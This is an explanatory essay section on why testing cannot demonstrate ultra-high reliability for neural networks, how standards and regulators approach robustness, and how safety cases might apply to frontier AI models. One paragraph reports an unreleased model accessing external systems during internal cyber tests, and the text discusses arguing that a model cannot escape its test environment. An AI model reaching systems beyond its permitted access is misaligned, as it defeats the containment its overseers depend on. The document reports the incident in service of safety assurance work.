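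When a network is too large for a proof, developers test it instead. *On the Formal Robustness Evaluation for AI-based Industrial Systems*, by Khedher, Awadid and colleagues, recommends that companies try formal verification first, attack the network if verification is infeasible, and use adversarial training if the attacks succeed. The order is sensible, but a network that survives the attacks hasn't been proven robust, and the evaluation has to start again after any retraining.

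Random failures are difficult to assess because of the number of tests needed. A common requirement for civil aircraft is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of flight. Littlewood and Strigini note that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of such a failure over 30 years, and an aircraft has many critical systems.

Also in 1993, Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to test for a similar requirement, a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour flight. A system that just meets it fails on average once in 10 billion hours. The expected time until testers see even one failure depends on how many copies they run:

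| Copies tested at once | Expected time to the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.14 million years |
| 10 | 114,000 years |
| 100 | 11,400 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

A test without any failures also provides less evidence than one might expect. Littlewood and Strigini consider an observer who knows nothing about a program except that it has run for t₀ hours without failing. The probability that it will run for another t hours is then

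t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the program has a 99% chance of surviving the next 10 hours but only a 50% chance of surviving the next 1,000. An observer who wants even odds of a billion failure-free hours would have to watch the program run for a billion hours without a failure. An observer who already has good reasons to trust the program needs less testing, but then most of the confidence comes from those reasons rather than from the tests. In one example, testers who have only 1,000 hours and want even odds of a million failure-free hours must essentially believe before they start that the program will run that long.

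Repairing errors as they appear improves reliability more and more slowly. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini discuss, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, while the mean time to failure grew less than fourfold. The most frequent errors appear first, so later ones take longer to find, and repairing them helps less. In some large systems, about a third of the errors each caused a failure only once in 5,000 years of operation. A repair can also introduce a new error, which is a bigger concern for neural networks because retraining to fix one error can change the output for any input.

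Testing is more practical for systems that act rarely. Butler and Finelli found that if a system makes one decision a day and a test takes a tenth of a second, testers need only about 1.3 years. An emergency shutdown system might act this rarely, but a car's camera network makes many decisions a second.

In 1993, Butler and Finelli thought that testers could rarely afford more than ten copies, but simulation now allows many more. By the same arithmetic, the test would take just over a year with a million simulated copies. However, the result would apply only to the simulator. If simulated pedestrians never fall over or carry a ladder, those cases go untested however long the simulation runs. Bloomfield and colleagues therefore ask for separate evidence that the simulated behaviour is realistic and that the simulator's own software works. If engineers adjust a vehicle's software to run in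 the simulator, they also have to justify applying the results to the unadjusted version.

IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, highly recommends statistical testing at its most demanding safety level. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the standard also recognises that ultra-high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate through such testing.

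Adding other kinds of evidence helps less than one might hope. A company could argue that its development process has always produced safe systems. If all ten earlier systems succeeded, and nothing else is known, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives (10 + 1)/(10 + 2), or a 92% chance that the next one will too. Combining this record with a long test gives more confidence than either alone, but not enough to support a failure rate as low as one in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini thought that proofs might eventually give practically complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, but in 1993 they knew of no such problem.

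The best argument for simple backup controllers and filters is that a proof about a few hundred lines of code, under measurable assumptions, can support a much stronger claim than any feasible amount of testing the network. The assumptions still need evidence, but a limit on steering or sensor error is easier to check than a network's behaviour on every possible road.

### Standards and regulation

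ISO/IEC 24029-2 is the international standard most directly concerned with certificates. It explains how to select, apply and manage formal methods for proving the robustness of neural networks, from design to operation. The properties it covers include stability, meaning that the output stays the same when the input changes, and reachability, which concerns the states an AI agent can reach in its environment. Pointwise robustness is a form of stability, and most closed-loop properties are about reachability. ISO/IEC state that local guarantees don't extend to other samples, even in the same dataset.

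ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers the safety of AI components in road vehicles and supplements the industry's existing safety standards. It calls for an assurance argument that connects the evidence about an AI component to its safety requirements, so a robustness result needs a stated purpose in that argument.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) calls its approach learning assurance. Every line of conventional aviation software must be traceable to written requirements, which is impossible for trained weights. In its 2024 concept paper, EASA therefore asks applicants to define the operating conditions, show that the data cover them, and provide evidence that performance carries over from training to use and that the trained model is stable and works in adverse conditions. The paper covers systems that assist people or work with them, but not more autonomous ones. In November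 2025, EASA opened a consultation on its first proposed rules for trustworthy AI in aviation.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their life. Providers must state the accuracy of their systems in the instructions. The article mentions backup plans as one way to achieve robustness and, where appropriate, requires measures against adversarial examples. It doesn't set a perturbation radius or a maximum failure rate, and it doesn't require a formal proof.

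This flexibility is reasonable, since no single radius would suit both a medical scanner and a program that sorts job applications. But it leaves the meaning of "appropriate" to technical standards, companies and regulators. A provider could present high certified accuracy at a tiny radius as evidence of robustness, and a regulator would need to ask which hazard that radius covers.

### Safety cases for frontier models

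Researchers now want to apply safety cases to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) say the debate about this is at an early stage and seek to rethink its foundations, drawing on the long use of safety cases in safety-critical industries. AMLAS, which Habli co-wrote, assumes a component with a defined task in a defined system, but a frontier model has no defined task or system.

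In the simplest safety case, the developer argues that a model isn't capable of a given harm. If a model can't write working attack software even with expert help, the developer doesn't have to show that it would refuse to. The evidence comes from tests of the model's abilities, and the argument gets weaker as models improve. Once a model has the ability, the developer has to argue that safeguards will prevent the harm. Formal proof can support parts of that argument, for example by showing that the software isolating the model blocks every connection not on an approved list.

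Developers may need a safety case before a model is ready for release. In August 2026, OpenAI tightened network access and permissions on its research systems after an unreleased model accessed external systems during internal cyber tests, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). The company also paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it strengthened its safeguards. A safety case written only for release would have come too late. A safety case for a training run would have to argue that the model can't escape its test environment, before anyone knows what the finished model will be able to do.

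Littlewood and Strigini complained that developers of conventional software usually combine different kinds of evidence informally and often unconvincingly, and their doubts apply strongly to neural networks. If a developer has released five models without a catastrophe and has no other evidence, their formula gives only a 6 in 7 chance that the next will be safe. Even that figure is too high, because the formula applies only if the next model is like the earlier ones, and developers build new models to be more capable.

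The people who write a safety case usually want it to succeed, which can bias their work. In 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors and had missed the main dangers, partly because those involved assumed that an aircraft with a 30-year record was safe anyway. The writers of a safety case for a frontier AI model have no such record to point to, but they may be under commercial pressure to finish it before a competitor releases a model. Independent reviewers can reduce this bias if they have access to the evidence and enough time to look for hazards that the developer left out.
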